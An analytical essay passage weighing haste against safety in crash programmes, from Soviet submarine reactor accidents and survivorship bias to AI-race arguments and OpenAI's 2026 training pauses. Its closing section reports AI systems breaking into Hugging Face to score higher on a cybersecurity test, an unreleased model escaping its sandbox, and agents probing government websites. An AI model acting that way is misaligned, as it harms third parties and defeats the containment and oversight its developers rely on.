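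Some of Ølgaard's sources say that K-19 had no emergency cooling system because fitting one would have delayed the submarine. Another says it had one that failed. If the first account is right, this was a bad trade of safety for speed. K-19 spent about two years out of service while the navy replaced its reactors. If fitting the system would have taken two months, leaving it out saved time on average only if the chance of such an accident was below about 8%. By July 1961, two of the first dozen or so Soviet boats had suffered a serious leak. Officials could not have known that when they designed K-19, but after K-8's leak they had good reason to keep K-19 in port until they had fitted a backup.

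The crack probably began with a mistake in the yard. During an early test of K-19, the pressure gauges failed and the pressure rose to about 400 atmospheres, twice what the pipes were designed for. The captain did not report the overload, so nobody made the necessary repairs, whereas a burst pipe on Nautilus led to a full replacement. But people remember these two stories because of how they ended, so a fair comparison also needs the accident records of both fleets.

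### Counting the accidents

Ølgaard collected 61 reported events aboard nuclear ships and rejected those he found unbelievable, leaving 41, one of them aboard a French ship. The table combines his results with Polmar's count of submarines. A criticality accident is a runaway chain reaction.

| | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear submarines completed by the end of 1980 | 121 | About 175 |
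| Credible accidents and incidents, all nuclear ships | 5 | 35 |
| Submarines lost at sea and never raised | 2 | 3 |
| Submarine reactors that lost their coolant | None known | At least 4 |
| Criticality accidents in submarines | None known | 5 |

The larger Soviet fleet does not explain the last two rows. Most Soviet boats had two reactors and most American boats had one, so the Soviet navy had nearly three times as many reactors. It had nine serious accidents. If American reactors had been equally dangerous, the US Navy could have expected about three, and its chance of having none would have been roughly 5%.

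Gaps in the records are a bigger problem. Ølgaard warns that more Western than Russian accidents may be missing, because by 1996 more was known about the Soviet fleet. The US Navy had strong reasons to keep quiet about small leaks, but a destroyed reactor would have been much harder to hide for decades, since the Navy would have had to replace it and account for any dead or injured sailors. Ølgaard also found that the reported Soviet accidents matched the physical evidence of dumped and damaged reactors well. The Soviet Union had dumped seven reactors in the Kara Sea with their fuel still inside, because accidents had made the fuel too difficult to remove.

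Some of the Soviet accidents had causes other than haste. The criticality accidents happened while reactors were shut down, often during refuelling. In 1965, workers lifted the lid of K-11's reactor too high with the control rods attached, which started a chain reaction. Nobody had marked the height limit correctly, and no neutron detectors were running. Similar accidents followed in 1968, 1970, 1980 and 1985, which shows that the Soviet navy had a problem learning from its mistakes, whatever its schedule.

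### What a pair of programmes can show

Rickover's team built a nuclear submarine quickly without leaving out safeguards, which shows that it was possible. But comparing the American and Soviet programmes can't establish how much of the difference in safety came from his methods, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

The Americans started about four years earlier. Rickover believed he was in a race and said America's enemies were already working on nuclear engines, but the Soviet submarine project had barely begun. A twelve-week delay for pipes is easier to accept when a programme is ahead than when it is trying to catch up. The United States was also richer, and its factories made better pumps, welds and instruments. Secrecy made it harder for Soviet crews and designers to learn from accidents on other boats. The Soviet state also tolerated more harm to its own people,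 as it had at Mayak.

Comparing programmes within the United States removes some of these differences. In January 1961 SL-1, a small Army reactor at the same Idaho site as Rickover's prototype, had a criticality accident that killed three men. The Army had access to the same American money, factories and nuclear knowledge as the Navy, but these were not enough to prevent the accident. This is only one case, and SL-1 was a different kind of reactor, but it suggests that management mattered too.

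### USS Thresher

The US Navy's loss of the submarine USS Thresher is a closer comparison. Thresher sank in the Atlantic on April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive after nine months in a shipyard. All 129 people aboard died. The Navy concluded that a seawater pipe had probably failed in the engine room and that the spray had disabled electrical equipment. Later surveys found no sign that the reactor's fuel had leaked.

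Rickover controlled Thresher's reactor plant but not its seawater pipes. He told Congress that the ship had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. The shipyard had tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship, and about 14% were below standard. If the rest were similar, Thresher sailed with some 400 more substandard joints. The Navy had replaced pipes on Nautilus because it couldn't tell which were bad, yet it left most of Thresher's joints untested even though ultrasound could identify the bad ones.

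Rickover had an obvious interest in blaming parts of the ship he was not responsible for, and the reactor may have played a larger role than his testimony suggested. It probably shut down automatically when the power failed, and the rules then required the crew to cut off the steam to protect it, which left the submarine without enough power to drive itself to the surface. Rickover's organisation later changed the procedures so that crews could recover power faster. The captain, John Harvey, was not poorly trained. Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* notes that he had studied under Rickover and served as reactor control officer on Nautilus. Strict standards for the reactor did not make the whole ship safe, and a rule that protected the reactor may have endangered the crew.

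After the loss, the Navy set up a certification programme called SUBSAFE for everything that keeps seawater out of a submarine or helps it surface. The Navy has since lost one nuclear submarine, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 without full certification. That record is encouraging, but submarine losses were rare to begin with, so it can't show how many SUBSAFE prevented.

### Did caution slow the Navy down later?

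Rickover ran the naval reactor programme until 1982, and critics say that the caution that helped in the 1950s later held back new designs. The main evidence, from Polmar, is that American submarines grew larger during the 1960s and early 1970s but kept the same reactor, so they became slower, while Soviet boats became faster. The Soviet Victor class, at more than 30 knots, included the world's fastest combat submarines from 1967 until at least 1976.

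American boats, though, were quieter and probably had better sonar, which matters a great deal to a vessel that depends on hiding. Ølgaard also lists three accidents or incidents in the small Alfa class, one of the fastest Soviet designs, whose reactors were cooled by liquid metal. K-27, an earlier Soviet submarine that tested liquid-metal cooling, had its coolant freeze in 1964 and suffered a severe reactor accident in 1968.

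Rickover was sometimes less conservative than the Navy. In 1954 the Navy chose a cheaper, slower type of nuclear submarine for its first small class, and he later blamed the decision on officers who lacked imagination. But Beach writes that Rickover removed anyone who looked like a possible successor. He ran American naval reactors for more than thirty years, so no rival American team had the chance to show whether a bolder design could have been just as safe.

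## Which cases survive to be counted

Navies kept some submarine accidents secret, so Ølgaard's list of them is probably incomplete. The list of crisis programmes that people argue about has a similar problem, because people usually judge only programmes that left records, and often only those that became famous. Drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted or were recorded is called survivorship bias. Even a perfectly fair historian can make this error, because it comes from an incomplete list rather than from personal bias.

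### Wald's damaged aircraft

The usual illustration is a story from the Second World War. The American military wanted to armour its bombers where returning planes had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places with the fewest holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for this scene. Wald belonged to a research group at Columbia University that answered the military's technical questions and rarely gave advice. But the story has some basis. W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group's research, later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald had worked out why this was a mistake.

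Wald's memoranda survived partly by luck. Wallis found a box of the group's papers when he moved house, and the analyst who sorted through it thought only Wald's were worth keeping. CNA, the research centre that published them in 1980, says analysts had already used Wald's method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) shows how to estimate what happened to planes that nobody could inspect. In one made-up example, 400 planes set out and 359 return. Of those, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Wald assumed that enemy fire brought down all 41 missing planes, so 160 planes were hit at least once. He also assumed that a plane had the same chance, q, of surviving each hit.

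He then imagined the same raid with harmless dummy bullets. If 68 planes really came back with one hit, about 68/q would have come back with one hit in the imaginary raid. For two hits the number is 29/q², and so on. Together these must make up the 160 planes that were hit:

68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160.

The solution is about 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. To find the weak parts, Wald compared where the holes were with where bullets should have landed, given each part's size.

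| Part | Share of exposed area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23% | 27% | 2% |

Armouring the places with the fewest holes, as the legend recommends, would have protected the wrong part. The fuel system had the fewest holes, but only because it was small. The engines had fewer holes than expected for their size, which showed that they were the weak point.

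Wald therefore needed to know how many planes had set out and where bullets tended to land, which the returning planes could not show. He pointed out that if the returning planes have holes in only one area, either the other areas are never hit or every hit to them is fatal. A list of rushed programmes that includes no disasters is just as ambiguous, because haste may be safe or the disasters may be missing from the list.

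The answer also depends on why the missing planes were lost. If ten of the 41 had crashed from mechanical failure without being hit, the chance that a hit downs a plane would fall from 15% to about 12%. The error could be much larger for an aircraft like the B-29, since other causes probably brought down more B-29s than the enemy did.

### Why risky strategies look good

Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, applied the same idea to business in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*. He argued that risky practices can look beneficial among surviving companies even if they don't affect average performance. Risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly, and the companies that did very badly are no longer around to study.

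Suppose 100 careful programmes all finish on time. Of 100 hurried ones, 50 finish a year early and 50 run a year late, so haste saves no time on average. But governments cancel 40 of the late programmes, and everyone forgets them. A historian then finds 50 hurried programmes that finished early and 10 that finished late, and concludes that haste saves eight months on average.

Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies, according to Krakovsky (2004). The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell realised that people also need these qualities to fail spectacularly. The leaders of celebrated crash programmes often had these qualities too, but that is weak evidence of whether their methods were good.

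In *Moonshots, investment booms, and selection bias in the transmission of cultural traits* (2021), Hirshleifer and Plotkin modelled what happens when people act on such lists. In their model, companies decide in turn whether to try a risky project, after seeing how it went for earlier ones. Companies that see every result always abandon a bad project eventually, but if they see a larger share of the successes than of the failures and don't allow for this, they may keep trying it forever.

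Suppose a type of project fails two times in three, and onlookers hear about every success but only a quarter of the failures. Out of 12 attempts, they hear of four successes and two failures, so a type of project that usually fails seems to work two thirds of the time. Anyone who knew there had been 12 attempts could work out that the six missing ones had all failed.

Both arguments are theoretical, and neither measures the bias in histories of government programmes. It may be smaller there than in business, because a bankrupt company may leave very little, while a cancelled public programme usually leaves budgets and files, with secret programmes the main exception.

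### Filters in both directions

Missing cases can also make haste look worse than it was.

| What drops out | Example | Effect on the verdict on haste |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried programmes that failed in secret or were abandoned | The Soviet N1 Moon rocket | Too favourable |
| Harm that came late or to people nobody followed | The prisoners who built Mayak | Too favourable |
| Accidents that a precaution prevented | Any further pipe bursts on Nautilus | Too favourable |
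| Shortcuts that caused no trouble | The crowded Voskhod capsule of 1964 | Too harsh |
| Deaths caused by waiting | Bomber crews lost while Britain held back Window | Too harsh |

The N1 shows how strong the first filter can be. While the Soviet Union kept the rocket's failures secret, many people in the West doubted that it had ever tried to land anyone on the Moon. A count of hurried Moon programmes in those years would have included only Apollo, which had succeeded.

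The losing side's gambles also get less attention. In 1944 Germany took the He 162 jet fighter from contract to first flight in about three months. Four days later, defective glue in the prototype's wooden wing caused a crash that killed the pilot. The aircraft saw little combat before Germany surrendered, and it rarely appears alongside the Liberty ships in popular accounts of wartime production.

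Accident inquiries produce the opposite distortion. Suppose 100 programmes take the same shortcut and 10 end in disaster. If investigators document all 10 disasters but historians write about only 10 of the 90 uneventful programmes, half the known cases are disasters, and the shortcut looks five times as dangerous as it was.

Deaths from waiting are harder to see because they are usually recorded under another cause. Bomber crews who might have survived if Britain had used Window sooner are counted as losses to German fighters and guns, and people who died before a vaccine reached them are counted as COVID-19 deaths. Officials who approve a harmful product may have to explain particular deaths, while those who delay a useful one usually face only an estimate of the deaths. Brazil was a partial exception. A Senate inquiry in 2021 investigated the government's delay in buying vaccines, but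 that delay had little to do with safety.

Missing cases can bias a judgement for or against haste, and neither bias is always the larger. For someone who starts from famous achievements, the missing failures probably matter most, so haste will look too good. Missing uneventful cases matter more for a safety engineer who learned from accident reports. Within a single programme, the largest gap is often the harm from waiting if the programme responds to an epidemic, or harm that appears late if it uses radiation or a new chemical.

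### Ten successes in a row

Even a complete record can mislead if it is short. Suppose a programme has the same chance p of failing each time, and one attempt does not affect the next. The chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.741

p ≈ 0.259.

So ten straight successes are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure chance of up to about 26% each time.

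| Successes in a row | Highest failure chance compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For long runs, dividing 3 by the number of successes gives nearly the same answer.

The 26% is an upper limit, and a best guess would be lower. If every failure chance between 0 and 100% seemed equally likely at the start, ten successes would imply a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, that the next attempt fails. Engineers may have tests and calculations that justify a much lower figure than the ten successes alone can.

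The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger accident. That record ruled out only a risk above 12% a flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, reported that risk estimates within NASA ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA would have needed about 300,000 successful flights in a row to support the managers' figure from its flight record alone. It eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

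A run of successes is even weaker evidence if someone chose it because it was a run of successes. Suppose 20 agencies each make ten independent gambles, and every gamble has a 26% chance of failure. The chance that at least one agency succeeds every time is about 64%. People may then study that agency's methods, though only luck distinguishes it from the others.

Larger samples reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. In another of Wald's examples, with 500 planes, the 95% range for the chance that a hit brings a plane down is still 9% to 20%.

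### When nobody is left to keep records

In the most extreme case, a failure kills everyone who could have recorded it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the past look safer than it was. They wrote about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, whose risks scientists estimate partly from traces on Earth. Observers can never find a past disaster that would have prevented their existence, and the paper calls this hidden part of history the anthropic shadow.

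Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity would survive it. Among the observers who exist today, the share who find such a catastrophe in their past is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

If a planet like Earth has a 50% chance of a catastrophe, and observers have a 10% chance of surviving one, then out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have a catastrophe and 50 of those keep their observers. The other 500 have no catastrophe and keep theirs. So 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or about 9%, show signs of a catastrophe, and the true chance is 5.5 times the apparent one. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history should give us "no confidence" in estimates for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

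Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow makes essentially no difference. The calculation above takes P as known, but the observers are trying to estimate it. He thinks two effects cancel. Given that life has survived, past frequencies suggest a true rate higher than the observed one, but the survival itself is evidence that the rate is low, because life is less likely to last on a dangerous planet.

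To see the cancellation, suppose P, the chance of a catastrophe, is either 50% or 10%, and both seem equally likely at first.

| Out of 1,000 planets | If the risk is 50% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 500 | 900 |
| Catastrophe, observers survive | 50 | 10 |
| Catastrophe, nobody survives | 450 | 90 |

Someone who finds no catastrophe in their planet's past is on one of 1,400 such planets, of which 900 are low-risk, so their confidence in the lower risk should rise from 50% to 64%. An astronomer watching safely from Mars should reach the same figure, even though nothing on Earth could have prevented the astronomer from existing. If there was a catastrophe, both should be 83% confident in the higher risk. The survivor compares the 50 high-risk planets that have survivors with the 10 low-risk ones, while the astronomer compares all 500 high-risk planets that had a catastrophe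 with the 100 low-risk ones. Thomas uses a similar Martian to argue that having been at risk oneself makes no difference to what one should conclude.

The anthropic shadow returns if observers treat their own survival as given and start with 50% confidence in the lower risk after taking it into account. Seeing no catastrophe in the record would then raise that confidence only to 52%. If catastrophes were always fatal, their absence would not raise it at all. The dispute is therefore about whether to count one's own survival as evidence.

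Rose (2024) started an online discussion about the paper, and most participants came to think that it should count. Trammell worked through an example with the same two risks and fatal catastrophes, and got the equivalent of the 64% under both main rival theories of how to reason from one's own existence. Lukas Finnveden showed that the two theories can differ slightly when there is more than one planet. He thought a significant shadow would need an odd rule, such as comparing oneself only with observers at the same stage of their civilisation's history. Neither he nor Trammell knew of anyone who had argued for that rule. Scott Alexander was less convinced, and thought the idea might be no stranger than other puzzles in the field.

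Toby Crisford had raised a similar objection to the shadow in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). In *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), Turchin still accepted the effect but thought it modest. He estimated that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would leave at least millions of years.

The critics have the better argument, because ignoring survival means throwing away relevant evidence. But a short record of survival still isn't reassuring. Although life's four-billion-year history is good evidence about the risk from asteroids, it provides almost none about a danger that people created last year.

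The first atomic test, in July 1945, was part of a crisis programme. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations showed that it would not. Those calculations were the reason to think the test was safe. One harmless explosion is by itself compatible with a failure chance of up to 95%, whether or not anyone could have survived a failure.

### Choosing cases fairly

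One remedy is to choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. Thomas gives the example of a man who finds ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This shows little or nothing about the diet, because he chose people who had already lived to 100. If he had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence.

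A researcher could use budgets or orders signed at the time to list every emergency project that a government approved in a given period, then trace what happened to each one. Nobody seems to have done this across wars, epidemics and technological races. The good examples all start from a complete list of cases, but only within one programme. The investigators of welded ships counted the whole fleet, and the Mayak studies start from everyone the main plants hired. Operation Warp Speed named the six vaccines it was backing, so anyone can check that the United States had authorised three of them by the end of 2021.

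Counting near misses gives researchers more evidence. A study of 100 of the welded wartime ships would probably have found about 21 that had cracked but none lost to fractures, so a count of losses alone would have missed the problem. This method works only if people look equally hard for near misses in every programme. Otherwise, the programme with the most honest reporting looks the most dangerous.

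Planners should also write down their forecasts, including the chance of an accident and the date when the slower course would finish. A single forecast is hard to test, but a set is easier. If officials approve 40 shortcuts and estimate a 5% chance of an accident for each, they should expect about two accidents. Eight would be strong evidence that they had underestimated the danger.

| Case | Cases fixed beforehand | Near misses counted | Forecasts recorded |
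|---|---|---|---|
| Welded wartime ships | Yes, the whole fleet | Yes, though masters missed some | No known estimate of the fracture risk |
| Mayak workers | Mostly, but not the prisoners | Partly, through radiation badges | None known |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes, six vaccines and their trial volunteers | Partly, through monitoring of side effects | A target for doses, which it missed |
| Shuttle flights before Challenger | Yes, all 24 | Yes, damaged seals | Yes, but they differed a thousandfold |
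| Artemis II | Only one flight with a crew | Yes, heat shield damage | Public disagreement, with few numbers |

The shuttle comes closest to meeting all three standards, which is one reason the verdict on Challenger is so firm. Good records let people judge a risky decision fairly afterwards, but they can help prevent one only if someone reads them in time.

These records measure harm much better than time saved. Apollo is a rare case with a written forecast of how long the slower course would take. A 1963 study ruled out a landing at acceptable risk before late 1971. If the study was right, the changes that followed saved more than two years. But George Mueller, who ordered it, had just taken over and wanted to change the plan he had inherited, so he had a reason to welcome a pessimistic forecast.

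## What the record says about racing in AI

Supporters of a faster American AI programme often cite past crash programmes, especially the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Many want the United States to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats people at every kind of mental task, or superintelligence, which would far exceed people. Few say outright that the old programmes were right to trade safety for speed, but that claim matters whenever someone proposes slowing down.

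### How people cite the precedents

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI and data centre companies and priority access to supplies. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes had both relied on contracts with industry. Asked about losing control of AI, he said the country would have to confront risks, and that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government.

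A year later, President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It told the Energy Department to build a computing platform for AI-driven science and demonstrate it within 270 days. The order also required cybersecurity standards and user vetting, and it did not use the Manhattan Project as a reason to skip safety steps.

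Both documents use the precedent to argue for money, priority and coordination, which involve financial risks rather than safety risks. The argument about safety tends to come up when someone suggests a delay. When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether he would support slowing AI development over safety fears, he cited China and said "Whoever wins AI wins" (The News International, *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?*, 2026). *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, cites a Reuters report that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

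Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. He thinks superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance, so democracies must build it first. In one of the essays, *IV. The Project*, he cites the Manhattan Project and the American response to COVID-19 as examples of the government reacting late and then very suddenly. He expects the same with AI by 2027 or 2028. Safety is one of his main reasons for wanting a long lead, because the leader could use some of that time to be careful.

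In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye prefers Warp Speed as a precedent to the Manhattan Project. He calls a new Manhattan Project unfeasible because private companies now employ most of the leading researchers. He wants the government to set benchmarks, coordinate computing power and protect laboratories from spies, and is certain that this would produce an AI able to speed up AI research tenfold within a year. Warp Speed is weak support for that certainty. The program didn't pay to develop Pfizer's vaccine, and vaccine makers had an agreed test of success, whereas Laye says that AGI is hard to define.

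People also cite the Manhattan Project in favour of caution. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation proposes a Manhattan Project for AI safety, in which the heads of the leading companies would disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety protocols. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over at least fifty other analogies for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, concludes that such analogies can inform policy even though the technologies differ greatly. The analogies are probably more useful for raising questions than for answering them.

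### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the racers' main assumption, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, but argues that this makes racing a bad idea. A rival that believed this would have a strong reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. If the rival could steal the results instead, the leading country would lose its advantage. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overturn their own country's democracy.

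They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only for fear that it won't. Their illustrative payoffs to one country are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
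| Race | 2 | 1 |

(The paper prints the 0 and the 2 the other way round, which must be a slip, since holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.)

If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better once q is above 1/9, or about 11%. This low threshold depends on winning alone being worth only 2. If winning alone were worth 9, holding back would be better only if a country were more than 50% confident that its rival would do the same. At 10 or more, no amount of trust would make holding back the better choice.

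Katzke and Futerman disagree with Aschenbrenner about how much winning a race is worth and how likely a treaty is to hold. Katzke and Futerman think winning is worth little, because the winner would still face war, loss of control and a concentration of power at home. Aschenbrenner thinks winning is worth a great deal. He also thinks a treaty is unlikely to hold, because either side could easily break it and race ahead. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could verify compliance, because a superintelligence project would be large and easy to tell apart from civilian AI.

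Several other writers share their worry. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Fortune (2025) reported that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that treating the AI race like the Manhattan Project could backfire.

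These are mostly arguments from theory. The argument from history, that past crises show it is worth cutting safety steps to win, needs five premises:

1. The rival threat is real.
2. Arriving first is decisive.
3. The safety steps that the programme drops really would have cost time.
4. The harm is bounded and repairable.
5. Problems will show in time to fix them.

Few people who cite the precedents state all five, but if any of them is false, the conclusion is much weaker.

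### The missing German bomb

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case in which the first premise failed. The scientists who urged America to build a bomb had good reason to fear a German one. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, and controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia.

But by mid-1942, when the Manhattan Project was just getting under way, German officials had decided not to try to build a bomb during the war. As an opinion piece on ZNetwork points out, the threat had largely gone before the American project gathered momentum. Allied leaders did not know this, so it helps little in judging whether they were right to start.

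The United States learned late in 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having an atomic bomb. A secret mission called Alsos was following the Allied armies across Europe to look for German nuclear research. In late November it reached Strasbourg, where its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, found this out from the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. German scientists had not yet got a reactor to work, which Enrico Fermi's team had done in Chicago two years earlier. Goudsmit recalled in his memoir that he told an American officer the United States would now have no need to use its own bomb, and the officer answered that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

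The project went on at full speed. In April 1945 Alsos found the unfinished German reactor in a cave at Haigerloch, which removed any remaining doubt. Germany surrendered in May, and the United States tested its first bomb on July 16, nearly eight months after the discovery in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the Los Alamos laboratory in December 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he seems to have been the only scientist to leave for that reason. In 1985 he wrote that most of the colleagues he asked had wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, while others hoped that it would save American lives in the war against Japan.

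The war against Japan was a serious reason to continue the project, but Japan was not close to a bomb either, so the project was no longer a race. The Hanford plutonium plant began releasing iodine-131 when it dissolved its first reactor fuel in late December 1944, a month after the Strasbourg discovery. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so storing each batch for another month would have cut these releases by more than 90%. The fear of a German bomb could no longer justify the releases, though ending the war with Japan a month sooner might have.

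Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2022 that policymakers should be wary of claims about new arms races, because mistaken claims have done harm before. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was one such claim. American politicians feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but satellite photographs in 1961 showed only a handful.

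Intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably get an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. People in the West doubted for years that there had been a Soviet Moon programme, although there had. These cases give some support to Kuiken, who told Axios that the United States should assume China might be further ahead than it seemed, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to say so.

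Under Kuiken's rule, no discovery could ever end the race. The Strasbourg papers, for example, would not have counted, because the Germans might have had a second, better-hidden project. Preparing for a surprise makes sense, but a government that gives up safety because of a rival should also say what evidence about the rival would change its mind.

Unlike with the German bomb, nobody has to guess whether the rival has competitive developers, because Chinese companies release capable AI models that anyone can test. Outsiders can't see as easily whether the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, or whether it would continue if the United States slowed down. The case for dropping safety steps depends more on those questions than on the quality of China's latest models.

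### How much does arriving first decide?

Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons and to the Gulf War of 1991. In that war, an American-led coalition with technology perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI scientists would do decades of military research in that time.

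The nuclear record doesn't support the case for racing in AI very well. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and during that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. Soviet spies also shortened the American lead by obtaining the bomb's design, which saved their country one to two years. Better security might have prevented that, but racing harder would not have.

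Aschenbrenner could answer that atomic bombs were scarce in the 1940s and did nothing to help design better ones. Superintelligence might speed up its own improvement, and he expects it could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. None of the historical cases worked like that, so they can't refute his view or support it. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is that different from earlier weapons can't consistently cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that racing to build superintelligence would be worthwhile.

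The second premise is also in some tension with the first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and that they already have a substantial lead in computing power. A substantial lead leaves the leader room for some caution, while a thin one means the kind of neck-and-neck race that Aschenbrenner considers the most dangerous.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

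In many of the past cases, the third premise was false. Providing clean wells for the villages on the Techa would not have delayed the Soviet bomb. NASA did not wait two days for an inspection, and a fire then stopped crewed flights for 21 months. Until recently there was little evidence about how much caution slows AI development, but in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important work.

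Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as part of an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its training. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

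OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Staff used the time to look for weaknesses in their research environments and extend their monitoring. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while staff gathered evidence from smaller runs.

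The second pause came about a month later, after AI agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It said in November that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

The two pauses total about 25 days. The table compares them with the delays Aschenbrenner imagines a careful leader might want, assuming the rival keeps working at full speed.

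| Delay | Share of a two-month lead | Share of a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two pauses, about 25 days | 41% | 3% |
| Three months for more confidence in a training run | More than all of it | 13% |
| Six months during very rapid progress | More than all of it | 25% |

The American lead probably shrank by less than the first row suggests, because other American companies kept training and OpenAI stopped only part of its work. But the 25 days do not include the large run that stayed on hold, and OpenAI has not said how much that delayed its next model.

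The benefit of the pauses is just as hard to measure. The first evidently did not fix everything, since a second incident soon followed. But the pauses did not have to reduce the risk of an accident by much to be worthwhile. If a serious accident would halt frontier training for a year, a two-week pause saves time on average when it cuts the chance of one by about 4 percentage points or more.

A company that pauses alone also risks falling behind its competitors, which is why many people in the industry want a joint arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted the government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated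 AI development" (quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, but only as far as the United States could do so without China catching up.

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Pachocki suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to collaborate but objected that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had paused in August.

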